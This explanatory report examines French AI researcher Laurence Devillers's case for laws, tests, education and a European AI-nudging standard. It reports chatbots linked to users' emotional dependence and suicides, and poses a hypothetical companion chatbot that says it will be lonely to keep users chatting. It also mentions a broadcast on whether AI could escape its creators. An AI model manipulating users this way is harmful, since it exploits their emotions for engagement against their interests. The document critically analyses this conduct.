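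Critics of such bodies say that they produce a lot of talk and little change. *L'Intelligence artificielle* (2024), from the French international relations institute Ifri, argues that many forums are trying to organise cooperation on AI and must now move beyond general principles. GPAI set out to do that, but its recommendations were not binding. Devillers's reply explains why governments should keep talking, but not how talking leads to results. Airbus is a better argument for joint investment than for another forum, because the countries behind it put money and factories into a product.

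### Dependence on American and Chinese firms

SKEMA Publika (2025), a French business school's think tank, cites a February 2025 speech by Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank. Draghi said that eight of the ten leading language models came from the United States and the other two from China.

Devillers worries more about the decisions that companies build into their systems than about market share. She explained this to Paris city councillors at a hearing on 20 September 2024, recorded in Ville de Paris' *Paris, l'IA et la participation citoyenne* (2025). She argued that a product that makes life easier also contains its maker's choices. She gave the example of the filters that stop a chatbot from answering dangerous questions, whose creators may not share the user's culture. She also said that chatbots overuse some words that are rare in most English but common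 in African English, and linked this to the underpaid workers who label data for the developers.

In the 2025 interview, she cited a test in which the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a British think tank, asked several chatbots 300 questions about Ukraine. She said ChatGPT repeated Russian sources and narratives three times as often as the others. This supports her case for independent testing better than her case for European products, because a European chatbot that searched the same websites could make the same mistake.

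### Law, standards and ethics

Devillers gave her latest warning in December 2026, when she said on Public Sénat, the French Senate's television channel, that "major risks" lie ahead without guardrails (Jourdin 2026, *« Sans garde-fous, on va vers des risques majeurs »*). The programme was about whether AI could escape its creators. A year earlier, she had dismissed talk of superintelligence as marketing and predicted that language models would remain "incapable of producing an action plan". That prediction now looks wrong, because such models plan and carry out long software projects. Her case for guardrails does not depend on it, because she is mainly concerned with how chatbots affect their users.

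In 2025 she named laws, technical standards and ethics as three "pillars" for bringing order to AI. The laws she listed were the EU's AI Act and its two main laws on online platforms, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act.

She supports the AI Act but considers it too weak on chatbots. The Act sorts AI systems by risk, and she said "we were misled" into putting chatbots in the moderate category. Children had since killed themselves after using them, and other users had become emotionally dependent. She found the Act's ban on subliminal manipulation too vague to prevent this. The ban is somewhat wider than she suggested, because it also covers deliberately deceptive techniques, but it applies only where significant harm is likely. Dependence that builds over months would be hard to prove. She contrasted the Act with an October 2025 California law that, as she described it, requires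 makers of companion chatbots to prevent emotional dependence.

Her second demand is for better tests. She said that universities and public research bodies evaluate AI models but large companies do not take the time, and that most evaluations use fixed sets of questions instead of real conversations. In her own experiment at the Sorbonne, students solved problems in logic, mathematics and general knowledge on paper, then again with ChatGPT, while the researchers recorded their requests. Some who had been right on paper switched to a wrong answer because the chatbot got it wrong, an effect that a fixed test of the chatbot alone would have missed. She gave the councillors no figures, so it is unclear how often students did this.

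Devillers said that nobody was testing the long-term effects. She studies robots that respond to the emotions of elderly people, and had great difficulty finding patients to follow because others considered the research dangerous. Her GPAI committee's plan to study co-evolution needed the same kind of long-term observation.

Devillers uses "ethics" mostly to mean education, not committees. She chairs the Blaise Pascal Foundation, which promotes mathematics and computer science and has made short lessons on harassment, on how products capture attention, and on letting a computer do one's homework. She complained that the education ministry was slow to adopt the lessons and spoke of a "cosmic void" in education.

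She wants people to learn some of the technology too. One of her examples is temperature, a setting that controls how random a chatbot's choice of words is. At zero, the system always picks the most likely next word. At higher settings it sometimes picks a less likely one, so the same question can get different answers. Her students had tried settings from 0.2 to 0.7 on tasks such as reproducing contracts, where she would expect zero. Users who don't know about the setting may mistake the variation in answers for intelligence.

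Devillers had earlier suggested that people could choose AI tools by an ethics index, but in 2025 she acknowledged that this had not happened.

### What a nudging standard would require

Devillers has recommended standards and also worked on them. *DEVILLERS Laurence*, an undated author's note from Futuribles, lists her as co-chair of an expert group on ethics and nudging at AFNOR, the French standards body. A nudge is a design that steers people's choices without forbidding anything, such as a pre-ticked box on a website.

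*CEN/CLC/JTC 21 N 148 AI-enhanced Nudging*, from the British standards body BSI, proposes a European standard on nudging by AI. It explains that law alone may not be enough, because AI can nudge people so subtly and widely that authorities struggle to enforce existing EU law on personal data and unfair commercial practices. The proposal excludes nudges that designers build directly into ordinary software, because it is clear who is responsible for those.

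A companion chatbot shows the difference (this example is not in the proposal). A user writes "good night", and the chatbot answers that it will be lonely. No employee wrote the sentence, and the next user will get another one, because the system has learned what keeps each person talking. Under the proposal, its maker would have to:

1. assess the risks before release and check that the system is legal;
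2. build in warnings for users;
3. decide whether the remaining risk is low enough to release the product;
4. monitor the system after release and involve outside groups in judging whether it deserves trust.

The standard would also give independent auditors a method for checking the maker's work.

The third step is the hardest. Suppose that 10 per cent of users are still chatting ten minutes after saying good night, and that this rises to 30 per cent when the chatbot says it will be lonely. The plea keeps an extra 20 users in every 100 chatting. An auditor can measure that, but needs a limit to decide whether it is acceptable. The proposal provides for "key indicators" but sets no limits. If the final standard sets none, two careful auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the same chatbot.

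### From a national proposal to an international standard

A national proposal usually goes through five stages:

1. Experts on a national committee, such as AFNOR's committee on AI, write a proposal.
2. National standards bodies decide whether to start a European project, an international one or a joint one.
3. A working group writes a draft, and the national bodies comment on it.
4. The national bodies open a revised draft to public comment.
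5. They vote on the final text. Countries in the European system then publish an approved European standard as their own.

JTC 21, a joint committee of the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, works on AI standards in Europe, and a joint committee of ISO and IEC does so internationally. According to DIN, the German standards body, the nudging project belongs to both committees, under a European working group on societal aspects and an international one on trustworthiness.

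The published notices do not name Devillers or AFNOR as the source of the proposal. Her group probably contributed, since it worked on the same subject. There is also a French link through Enrico Panai, an AI ethicist who works in France. His StandICT.eu profile lists both the nudging standard and AFNOR's ethics committee on AI among his activities.

The project has been slow:

| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
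| 24 October 2022 | First European project deleted |
| 25 March 2025 | Joint European and international project begins |
| By December 2025 | Committee draft approved, with comments |
| 18 June to 7 August 2026 | Public comment on the revised draft in Greece |

Genorma's *AI-enhanced nudging* gives the first date, and *Artificial intelligence* (2026), from the Greek standards body ELOT, gives the last. The first project ended about five weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so Europe had no active project on AI nudging in the two years when chatbots reached the general public.

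CEN and CENELEC decided on 30 September 2025 to postpone new proposals that did not directly serve the AI Act, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The second project, on nudging, narrowly avoided another delay because it had begun six months earlier.

The draft nudging standard does not support the AI Act either. The European Files lists the ten subjects on which the European Commission requested standards for the Act, including risk management, transparency and human oversight. Nudging is not among them, and EVS's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), from the Estonian standards body, links the draft to no EU directive or regulation. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the Act, but the nudging standard would not offer that advantage. A chatbot maker could ignore it unless customers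 asked for it, so for now it cannot close the gap that Devillers sees in the law.

### Who writes the standards

Another objection is that standards let companies write their own rules. Hub France IA (2024), a French association for the AI sector, presents this as a reason to take part, because members who work through AFNOR can shape the details that will, in practice, become legal requirements.

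Devillers describes standards as something industry creates, but she sees few companies taking an interest, even though they will need standards to certify and sell their products. The opposite concern is that companies have too much influence over standards. Both concerns can be right, because if few companies take part, those that do have more influence.

About 200 participants from 22 European countries registered for JTC 21's meeting in November 2025, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Consumer groups, trade unions, small businesses and several non-profit organisations were represented, but the newsletter does not give the number of participants from large companies. The Commission blamed the committee's long delays largely on a shortage of technical experts. This shortage favours organisations that can pay specialists to attend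 for years. The public comment stage is a partial remedy because anyone in a member country can respond to a draft, but the experts have already settled its structure by then.

The nudging texts also differ on whom the standard is for. BSI's *Artificial intelligence. AI-enhanced nudging* says the standard will support groups that protect consumers and workers, as well as organisations that use nudges. The summary of the 2026 draft in ISO's *Artificial intelligence — AI-enhanced nudging* mentions only organisations. A summary is weak evidence of what the full draft contains, but unions and consumer groups would have good reason to check.

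### Whether European rules slow European firms

After the Paris summit of February 2025, Revue Politique et Parlementaire argued that Europe must control the risks of AI without holding back its companies. It cited DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that nearly matched American performance with modest resources. Atlantico's *Siri / UE* (2026) warned that European rules could delay important AI products or keep them out of Europe.

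Devillers calls herself "very pro-technology" and sees standards as a way into the market, since companies need them to show that their products comply with the law. Her Californian example is also a useful reply, because it shows that American companies face rules at home. Complying with rules still costs money, and a small European company may find them harder to afford than a large American one. But lighter rules would not solve Europe's shortage of money. Draghi estimated that reviving the European economy as a whole would take €750 billion to €800 billion of investment a year.

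In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems until the supporting standards were ready. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reported that the final amendment postpones them to December 2027 and August 2028. The delay has little bearing on Devillers's main complaint, because the Act does not treat most chatbots as high-risk.
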